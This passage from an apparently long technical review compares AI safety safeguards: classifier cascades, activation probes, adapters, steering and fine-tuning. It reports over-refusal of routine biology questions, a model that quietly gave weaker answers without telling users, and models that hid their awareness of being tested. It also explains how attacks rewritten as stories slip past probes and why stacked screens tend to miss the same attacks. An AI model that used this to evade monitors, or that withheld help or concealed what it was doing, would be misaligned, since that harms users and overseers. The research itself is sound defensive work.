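The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. A newer large classifier and better software account for a factor of 3, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the calculated 2.3.

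A cascade also makes the small classifier's false alarms do less harm. If it wrongly flags a chemistry question, the larger classifier can still let the question through. But the larger classifier never sees the attacks that the small one misses. If the small classifier catches 98% of attacks and the larger one catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches only about 93%. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection.

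Escalating less traffic can't reduce the cost below 0.33. Saving more requires something much cheaper to read everything.

### Probes that reuse the model's own work

A probe can do this because the main model has already done most of the computation. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

Here h_t is the activations at token t, w and b are the probe's weights, and σ turns the score into a probability. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

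Training a probe to score unfinished replies is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question about fertiliser, and only one goes on to explosives. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position's loss in proportion to exp(z_t), where z_t is the probe's score before the sigmoid σ. Positions that the probe scores as harmless then count for very little, so it can give the opening a low score and still learn from the part where the conversations differ. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight. Cunningham and colleagues also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop a reply.

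Tests of the method used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system to test it). A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone or combining two external classifiers.

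The 2026 production system runs a probe on every exchange, sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the Haiku classifier and combines the two scores. Because the probe adds almost no compute, the system uses about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the classifier on every exchange. The earlier cascade used 43%, about eight times as much, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

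| System | Computation relative to separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last system uses over 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. If the separate classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed for serving, a system using 3.5% as much as they did would add about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic gives for the new design.

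Most of the apparent improvement in refusals came before the exchange classifier, the cascade and the probe. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of January 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Its 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on which the system ran in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them.

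Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. At the earlier cascade's rate, the same effort would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The trial therefore can't show that the new system is harder to break than the cascade, though the large saving in computation did not make it obviously easier. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most questions in a field) against the two-classifier cascade, but this took considerable effort and automated tools.

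### Long prompts and determined attackers

Google has also put probes into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. In the paper's cascade, the probe's score decides the case when it is very high or very low, and a Gemini model with written instructions judges the rest. A cascade with Flash as the judge made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, Flash must have been reading only about 2% of the prompts. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

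A probe that averages its scores for individual tokens can work on short prompts but fail completely on long ones. Suppose that 100 harmful tokens score +10 each and all others score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is +0.1, and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the length of Google's long test prompts, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the harmful passage. Taking the highest token score instead catches the passage, but then any one of the 900,000 tokens could cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise, averaging the scores within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average.

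| Screen | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory and training cost 22 times as much.

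For the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as part of a story. The window probe then missed almost five times as many attacks as before, and Flash missed more than twice as many. The highest-token probe's 3.9% isn't a useful result, because that probe flags nearly half of all harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. A cascade doesn't solve this, because a story that the probe scores as clearly harmless never reaches the larger model.

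These probes read only prompts. Anthropic's system also reads the reply, and a disguised request often becomes obvious once the model starts to answer it. This may partly explain why the two companies' screens differed in how well they withstood attacks. The screens also cover different subjects, and in cybersecurity, requests for help with attack and defence look very much alike.

### Adapters, between a probe and a full classifier

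A linear probe can only add up weighted activations. A separate guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, can do much more but has to process the whole text again. Apple's safety adapters fall between the two. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran a small network with 25 million parameters beside Qwen2.5 7B and fed it the larger model's activations at every layer. The small network sends nothing back, so the larger model's computation stays the same.

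Each screen's score is its AUC, the probability that the screen ranks a random unsafe example above a random safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect screen scores 1.

| Screen | Extra computation | Hate speech | Unsafe prompts | Unsafe replies | Invented facts in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model, 25M | under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | under 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
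| Adapter, 25M | under 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate model, 7B | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The separate 25M model and the adapter are the same size, so access to the activations explains the difference between them. That access matters most for detecting invented facts, which are hard to spot without the larger model's representation of the text. On the other tasks, the simple probe was already close. Krishna and colleagues don't claim that the adapter beats the 7B model on unsafe prompts and replies, because they may not have found the best training settings for the 7B model.

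AUC averages over every possible threshold, but a deployed screen has to work at a very low flag rate. A screen with an AUC of 0.98 can still catch few attacks if it is allowed to flag only one exchange in 2,000. The experiment also included no attackers trying to fool the adapter.

Krishna and colleagues built another adapter that changes next-token scores, and used the classifier to switch it on only for unsafe prompts. On Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training, this cut harmful help on the StrongReject test by 93% and kept 98% of the model's score on a conversation test. Fine-tuning cut harmful help by the same amount but kept only 90% of the conversation score. Together, the two adapters increased computation by less than 2%.

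### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate screen will mostly stop innocent people if harmful requests are rare enough. Let h be the share of exchanges that are harmful and f the share that the screen flags. The screen can't correctly flag more harmful exchanges than there are, so

share of flags that are correct ≤ h / f

If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the screen flags 0.05% of exchanges, at most 2% of flags are correct (0.00001/0.0005). Out of 10 million exchanges, the screen would stop 5,000, at least 4,900 of them by mistake. At the January 2025 flag rate of 0.38%, at most about 0.26% of flags would be correct. The harmful share is an assumption, and if it were 1 in 10,000, up to 20% of the newer system's flags could be correct.

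To set the threshold for Google's probe, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, but gave false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions less than half the weight of missed attacks. As a result, the chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions. The average false alarm rate can therefore be low even when the rate is much higher for people who work in a sensitive field.

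If most flags are wrong, a classifier score is poor grounds for banning a user, and refusing flagged requests outright annoys many innocent people for each attacker it stops. One alternative is to send flagged requests to a less capable model.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to flag requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. Flagged requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had deliberately made the classifiers too cautious so it could release the model sooner. The 5% figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% because a session can contain many exchanges. If a session had twenty independent exchanges, a 5% rate per session would mean about 0.25% per exchange.

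Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Approved cybersecurity organisations can use the same model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity restrictions, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Because the restrictions are not in the weights, Anthropic can offer both versions without training and serving two models, and a Fable 5 session that triggers no classifier loses essentially nothing.

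The drawback mainly affected people with questions about biology. The technology site Silicon Canals reported that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer were going to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, confirmed that the company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. By then it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut rerouted biology requests by about 85%. The correction took about two months and did not change the main model. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by this time Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

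Anthropic initially treated requests about building frontier language models differently. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, by the commentator mkotlikov, reports that according to the company's documentation, Fable 5 would answer these requests itself but less effectively, without telling the user. It would do this through altered prompts, steering vectors or small fine-tuned additions. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). After complaints, it apologised and made the restriction visible. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8, and programs that call the model receive a reason, according to an announcement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced. A hidden restriction makes false alarms worse, because a user who gets a poor answer has no reason to rephrase the question, try another model or report a mistake.

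### Translating activations into text

A probe gives a score for one kind of problem that its developer knew to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool developed at Anthropic that describes activations in words. It consists of two language models trained together. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, though in tests they became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being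 tested without saying so.

Written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to how models solve problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

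Translating activations into text also takes far more compute than running a probe. The model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model it describes, so a 50-token description takes about 50 forward passes through a network of the same size. Describing the activation at every token would multiply the compute needed for serving by about 50, so the method is practical only for samples of traffic or for exchanges already selected by a screen that uses less compute.

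## Direct comparisons on the same models

Most of the studies discussed so far tested one kind of intervention, and each used its own models, tests and judges, so comparing their results doesn't show whether it is better to change the weights or to intervene while the model runs. A few studies have tried both on the same models.

### What a fair comparison needs

The same safety intervention can make one model safer and another less safe. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested safety methods on open-weight reasoning models. Fine-tuning on STAR-1, the set of about 1,000 safety examples, cut the attack success rate from 86.9% to 41.0% on Qwen3-8B but raised it from 26.5% to 71.7% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

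The choice of tests matters just as much. In Lee and colleagues' tests, ThinkSafe hardly raised Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rate. When Ri and colleagues applied ThinkSafe to the same model, the rate rose from 6.0% to 44.6%, but they used different judges and a different set of 2,885 harmless requests. Their training details may also have differed.

The operating points must match too. One can adjust both methods until they give the same benefit and then compare the side effects, or vary the strength of each and compare the whole curves. Steering has an obvious setting for this, but fine-tuning has a strength too. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both as changes to one layer:

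h_out = (W + m₁ΔW) h_in + (b + m₂Δb)

Here W is the layer's matrix of weights, and b is a list of constants that the layer adds to its result. Fine-tuning changes W by ΔW and sometimes b by Δb, while a fixed steering vector is only a Δb. The multipliers m₁ and m₂ set the strength of these changes, so a developer could halve or double a fine-tuning change.

Xu and colleagues trained ordinary weight changes, LoRA and steering vectors on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, then varied the multiplier applied to each. All three followed a similar pattern. A larger multiplier made the model favour the trait more, up to a point, while its ability to give a usable answer was highest with the multiplier near zero and then declined.

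Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on AxBench, using a combined score from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency. On Gemma, supervised training scored 1.45 with ordinary weight changes, 1.52 with LoRA and 1.45 with a steering vector. On Qwen, the steering vector did best at 1.58, compared with 1.13 for ordinary weight changes and 1.32 for LoRA. A vector computed by averaging differences, without training, scored only about 1 on either model. Training the vector therefore mattered more than whether the change was in the weights or the activations. These tests mostly covered style and personality, and they left safety-critical content largely unexplored.

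### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present a much broader set of tests called SteerScope. They ran 23 methods on two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make the model's replies express a concept from a list of 500, and a judge model scored the result from 0 to 2. They also measured eleven side effects, including losses in fluency, mathematics and truthfulness, and changes in social bias, attack success and over-refusal.

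Two of the baselines only add an instruction to the prompt. One uses an instruction that another language model wrote for the concept, and the other uses a fixed sentence. Two more, LoRA and full fine-tuning, change the weights. A-PSR, one of the strongest steering methods, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt on the activations. It acts at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token.

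The table gives selected results for English instructions. "Gain" is the rise in the concept score, and "relevance lost" is the fall in a separate score, also from 0 to 2, for addressing the user's original question.

| Method | Gain, 2B model | Relevance lost, 2B | Gain, 9B model | Relevance lost, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Fixed-sentence prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
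| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| A-PSR (steering) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| FLAS (steering) | 1.06 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Averaged differences (steering) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt also had worse side effects overall. On the full set of concepts, A-PSR raised the 9B model's concept score by 1.30 but worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their range.

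That average gives every side effect equal weight, which may not suit every deployer. Yang and colleagues therefore recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat the written prompt on both concept and side effects. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, the figure dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Steering could still be the better choice for a deployer who cares about only one or two side effects.

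Steering has done better than prompting in narrower tests. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which introduced A-PSR, reports that its best version outperformed prompting on all three models in one set of tests. SteerScope's results also favour steering when the score covers only concept, relevance and fluency, with A-PSR gaining 1.18 on the 9B model and the written prompt 1.03. The advantage disappears when the score also includes the other side effects.

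Steering also works less well than prompting when the target behaviour is specific. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a trained steering vector on Gemma-2-9B scored 2.94 for the broadest behaviours and 1.72 for the most specific, while prompting stayed around 3.0. This could be a problem for safety rules that depend on fine distinctions, such as allowing a model to explain how a poison acts but not how to make it.

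The comparison is less informative about fine-tuning. On the larger model, the written prompt beat LoRA and full fine-tuning on both gain and relevance. However, the fine-tuned models were trained on only 72 example replies per concept, and Yang and colleagues tested them at a single strength. To save computation, they ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts. LoRA depended heavily on the amount of data. Its gain on the combined score was 0.69 with 144 labelled examples per concept, half of them showing the concept, and 0.09 in a separate test with 24. A-PSR still gained 0.91 with 24.

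Both fine-tuning and steering did more damage when the instructions were in a language the training examples didn't cover. With instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, LoRA's loss of relevance on the 9B model rose from 0.19 to 0.51 and A-PSR's from 0.20 to 0.27. The written prompt's loss was 0.08.

The SteerScope targets are general concepts, and no one in the experiment tried to persuade the model not to express them. Some users do try to persuade models to ignore safety instructions, so prompting may do worse against jailbreaks than it did here.

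*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compares steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including safety-related ones such as deception and manipulation. Steering produced these misaligned behaviours about as strongly as prompting did (71.3 against 69.4 out of 100). Across all behaviours, however, steered replies scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted replies scored about 80 and 88. These averages cover all trials, and Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20, with relevance and coherence approaching zero at the highest strengths. If the averages include those settings, much of the gap comes from badly chosen strengths.

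### Safety methods for reasoning models

Ri and colleagues at Princeton University compared three inference-time and six training-time safety methods. The inference-time methods all insert text into the model's chain of thought. SafePath puts a short safety reminder at the start, PSR (unrelated to A-PSR) makes the model review its reasoning at intervals, and SafeRemind adds a reminder when the model seems about to settle on a decision. Among the training-time methods, SafeKey fine-tunes on safety reasoning with extra objectives, and RAPO and STAIR use preference optimisation.

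Four classifiers judged the replies to 2,500 harmful requests, chosen to be difficult, and to the 2,885 harmless ones. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| PSR (inference) | 86.9% / 6.1% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 29.8% / 42.7% |
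| SafeRemind (inference) | 80.8% / 11.0% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 21.3% / 49.2% |
| SafePath (inference) | 68.2% / 13.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% |
| STAR-1 (training) | 41.0% / 45.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| SafeKey (training) | 56.3% / 28.0% | 52.7% / 33.5% | 71.0% / 19.4% |
| R1-ACT (training) | 57.0% / 37.8% | 53.5% / 39.2% | 54.6% / 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe (training) | 30.9% / 44.6% | 40.8% / 40.8% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
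| RAPO (training) | 34.7% / 35.0% | 55.4% / 53.4% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
| STAIR (training) | 53.8% / 45.3% | 47.5% / 38.8% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

No method lowered both attack success and over-refusal on any of these models, or on Olmo-3-7B-Think, the fourth model in the study. On Qwen3-8B, the inference-time methods cut attack success by at most 19 points. Training cut it by 30 to 56 points but raised over-refusal by 22 to 40. On the other models, training was less predictable, and several methods raised both rates.

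Few of the methods can be compared at the same attack success or over-refusal rate, but some pairs come close. On Phi-4-Reasoning, SafePath and STAR-1 reduced attack success to similar levels (31.9% and 35.8%), but SafePath had a much higher over-refusal rate (71.9% versus 45.3%). On Olmo, SafePath and RAPO both refused about half of the harmless requests, but attacks succeeded more often with SafePath (30.7%) than with RAPO (17.7%). Training did better in both pairs. However, PSR did slightly better than STAR-1 on both measures on Olmo, and ThinkSafe and SafeRemind struck a similar balance on GPT-OSS-20B. Whether it is better to intervene in training or at inference time therefore depends on the model and the method.

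Ri and colleagues argue that these models make little use of their reasoning when deciding whether to refuse. A probe that read the activations at the first token of the chain of thought predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. They also cut chains of thought off after the first fifth and generated eight final replies from each. If q is the share of replies that refuse, the quantity

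4q(1 − q)

is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the replies agree. Its average was below 0.2, roughly the value for a 95–5 split, so the rest of the reasoning would rarely have changed the outcome.

An early decision would explain why SafePath's reminder at the start had the largest effect of the three methods on Qwen3-8B and PSR's later reviews had none. It doesn't explain why all three had almost the same effect on Phi-4-Reasoning. The reminders also reduced reconsideration. With SafePath, Olmo's reasoning changed sides in a way that significantly altered the outcome 0.03 times per chain of thought, down from 0.19.

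The study's inference-time results apply only to methods that insert text. Ri and colleagues did not test steering, mixing in a safer model's probabilities, or external classifiers.

### One vector, used at either stage

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making things up). A developer can subtract it while the model is running. They can also add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which researchers call preventative steering. Both methods use the same vector, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

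Adding a vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning that trait. Suppose a model shows the trait at level 2, and the fine-tuning data shows it at level 10. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to make up the difference of 8. If the vector already supplies those 8, the gradient barely pushes the weights toward the trait, and the trait returns to about 2 when the developer removes the vector. If the vector supplied 9, training would push the weights slightly the other way and leave the trait at 1 after the vector is removed.

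Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared inference-time steering with preventative steering. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training, which raised its accuracy on those facts from 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. For each method, they found the strength that returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20 out of 100. At those strengths, accuracy on the new facts was 37% with inference-time steering and 79% with preventative steering. Inference-time steering also substantially lowered the MMLU score, while preventative steering preserved it.

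Chen and Arditi suggest that new facts and invented ones are much alike to the model because neither was in its original training. Subtracting the hallucination vector could therefore suppress both. Preventative steering, however, requires the developer to choose the trait and strength before fine-tuning, and to fine-tune again to change either.

Those results covered knowledge but not safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination and increased the strength of preventative steering from 0 to 3.

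| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell by 68 points while the MMLU score stayed between 69.6% and 70.3%. The drop in attack success was by far the largest effect, and a developer who tested only knowledge and hallucination would have missed it.

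In this case the side effect was welcome, but it may not be a new safety gain. Without steering, attack success on Qwen2.5-7B was 20% after fine-tuning on sycophancy data and 72% after fine-tuning on hallucination data. The hallucination data had apparently damaged the model's refusals, and preventative steering may mostly have stopped this. Tang and colleagues also didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so attack success could have fallen partly because the steered model refused more requests of every kind.

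Preventative steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction varied between tests. On Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while the share of unsafe XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the XSTest share rose from 42% to 59%, and attack success on HarmBench did not change overall.

In their audit, Tang and colleagues couldn't compare the two uses of the vector at equal trait strength. Fine-tuning on the trait data raised trait scores to 89–100%, and preventative steering still left them above 59% in five of six cases. They applied inference-time steering to the original models because the vectors came from those models' activations. Those models' scores started between 4% and 34% and mostly fell below 6%. Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned models, as Chen and Arditi did, would have given both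 methods the same starting point. Tang and colleagues also ran the safety tests only on preventative steering, so their results don't show which use of the vector affects refusals less.

### How far the results carry

Across these studies, stronger interventions generally have worse side effects, whether they change the weights or act on the model as it runs, and capability scores are a poor guide to changes in refusal. The evidence comes from small models, though. The largest model in any of the comparisons between inference-time and training-time methods has 20 billion parameters, and Ri and colleagues acknowledge that much larger reasoning models might behave differently.

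Nearly all the scores come from automated judges. SteerScope's judge for concepts, relevance and fluency follows AxBench, which checked the judge against five people who each rated 30 replies. The people's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's, so the judge is about as reliable as one human rater, though human raters often disagree. Averaging over thousands of replies removes much of the random error but not consistent bias, such as a preference for a particular style.

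The evidence on preventative steering is the thinnest. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the dip in Llama's attack success to 14.5% before it rose again to 22.0% is hard to interpret. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* (Samyani and colleagues, 2026) compares preventative steering with another training-time method, inoculation prompting, which adds a prompt asking for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues found that the two methods work through different mechanisms.

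In two experiments by Samyani and colleagues, both methods eliminated emergent misalignment, but the unprotected models gave misaligned answers only 1.4% and 2.6% of the time, and the test had just eight questions. A commenter pointed out that sampling more answers to the same eight questions doesn't make up for having so few.

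## Using several interventions together

Most large services use more than one intervention. Anthropic, for example, trains its models to refuse harmful requests and also screens prompts and replies. Two interventions are composable if each keeps its effect when a developer adds the other, and if their combined side effects do not exceed the sum of the separate ones. For any one side effect, such as over-refusal or computation, the second condition is

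side effect(A with B) ≤ side effect(A) + side effect(B)

Adding the separate overheads of combined interventions can give the wrong total even in simple cases. Best-of-three sampling triples the computation, and an output classifier might add 20%. If the classifier has to read all three candidates, the total is 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 times the original, but adding the overheads gives 1 + 2 + 0.2 = 3.2.

How well two interventions work together depends largely on whether they change the same parts of the model. Screens change none of them, since they only read the traffic and block some of it. Steering vectors can interfere with each other because they all change the same activations, and successive rounds of training can interfere because they change the same weights. A steering vector may also stop working as intended if the weights change after the developer computes it.

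### Several screens on the same traffic

Suppose three screens each wrongly stop 0.5% of harmless requests, and any of them can block a request. If their mistakes are independent, the share wrongly stopped is

1 − (1 − 0.005)³ ≈ 1.49%

If three screens each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests, together they block at most 1.5%, and only 0.5% if all three make exactly the same mistakes. To guarantee that the total stays within 0.5%, a deployer has to limit each screen to about 0.17%, and each will then miss more attacks. A fair comparison of three screens with one therefore holds the total rate of wrongly blocked requests constant.

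Missed attacks are harder to predict. If each screen misses 10% of attacks, independent screens would all miss the same attack only 0.1% of the time. Real screens usually do worse, because an attack that fools one is more likely to fool another. For two screens with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between their misses,

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

With miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, both miss 3.7% of attacks instead of 1%.

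Screens' misses can be correlated simply because some attacks are harder to spot than others. Suppose a tenth of attacks are well disguised, and each of the three screens misses 82% of those and 2% of the rest. Each screen still misses 10% overall, but all three together miss 5.5%, which is 55 times the 0.1% that independent screens would miss. An attacker who discovers the disguise will use it every time, and 55% of those attacks will get through. Google's probe and the much larger Gemini model shared a similar weakness to attacks rewritten as stories.

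Screens work best together when they fail for different reasons, which is why Anthropic combines the scores of a probe and a classifier. Filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data can add another safeguard, because disguising a question doesn't help an attacker much if the model never learned the answer.

Running checks in parallel causes less delay than running them in sequence, but takes the same amount of computation. Checks of 30, 50 and 200 milliseconds take 280 milliseconds in sequence and 200 in parallel. Because a request has to wait for the slowest check, if each of the three is unusually slow 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 3% of requests will be delayed. Some steps can't run in parallel. For example, a system that judges complete candidate replies has to generate them first.

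### Adding a screen to a steered model

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why some defences miss the same attacks. AlphaSteer and several similar methods intervene only when the activations in a layer look unlike those of harmless requests. Mitra argues that none of them can stop an attack whose activations look harmless in that layer, however often they check. This claim is close to true by definition, and it doesn't establish how easily an attacker could produce such activations. Still, it is a good reason for a second screen to check something else, such as the beginning of the reply.

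Mitra tested this idea in June 2026, but added a note in November saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported. The paper compared five approaches, including no defence, on seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. It used 40 prompts for each of four kinds of attack and 20 for a fifth. On two of the models, Mitra also tried a joint system in which AlphaSteer steered the model and a probe stopped the reply if its first few tokens looked harmful.

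The paper reported that the joint system let through 3 of 180 attacks on Mistral-7B and 1 of 180 on Llama-3.1-8B. AlphaSteer alone let through 20 on Mistral and 21 on Llama, and the same probe with a different kind of steering let through 68 on Mistral and 6 on Llama. Even if the code had been correct, 40 prompts per attack would leave wide margins of error. With no successes in 40 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 9%.

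Mitra also reported that accuracy on 250 MMLU questions was 51.6% under every approach, while the share of harmless replies with unnecessary disclaimers rose from 20% to 36% under fixed steering on Mistral-7B. The errors affect these results too, although sounder studies of combined weight changes also found that MMLU misses important interactions.

A detector that only reads the model's internal signals can't weaken refusals that the model has already learned. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, built one for Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, two models that accept images and text. These models send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, and the detector reads the scores that decide which ones. On a test in which four-fifths of the requests were unsafe, it cut Qwen3-VL's error rate from 33.6% to 4.4%. The best prompt cut it to 23.1%, the best steering setting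 to 32.1% and the best fine-tuning to 33.1%. With the detector, false refusals rose from 3% to 5.5% on Qwen3-VL and from 3% to 12% on Kimi-VL.

Kimi-VL's score on a general test also fell from 43% to 37%. The detector doesn't alter the model's answers, so it probably blocked some of the test questions.

Adding steering or fine-tuning after building such a detector is riskier because either can change the signals the detector uses. Mitra trained the response probe on an unsteered model and did not examine how AlphaSteer's changes affected the probe.

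### Steering toward several behaviours

Two steering vectors added at the same layer can weaken or strengthen each other. If both have length one and the cosine of the angle between them is c, their sum pushes along each direction by 1 + c instead of 1. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert tones, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic tones. At length one, adding the concise and expert vectors would therefore give each 55% of its intended push, and adding the casual and empathetic ones would give each 146%.

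A long vector can also outweigh a short one. If the concise vector were three times as long as the expert one, adding both would give a push of 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35 along the expert direction, which would move the model away from sounding expert.

Removing the overlap between the vectors doesn't fully solve this. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) computed vectors for 36 writing styles and applied up to four at once to two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tried making the vectors orthogonal, adding each at a different layer, and averaging them in two ways. Every method weakened the intended styles, by at least 15% with two vectors and by more as they added others. The usual trade-off between strength and coherence remained, and the best strength varied across settings. *SYNC* (2026) describes earlier work where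 using different layers worked better than combining the vectors, though combined vectors sometimes suppressed a behaviour entirely.

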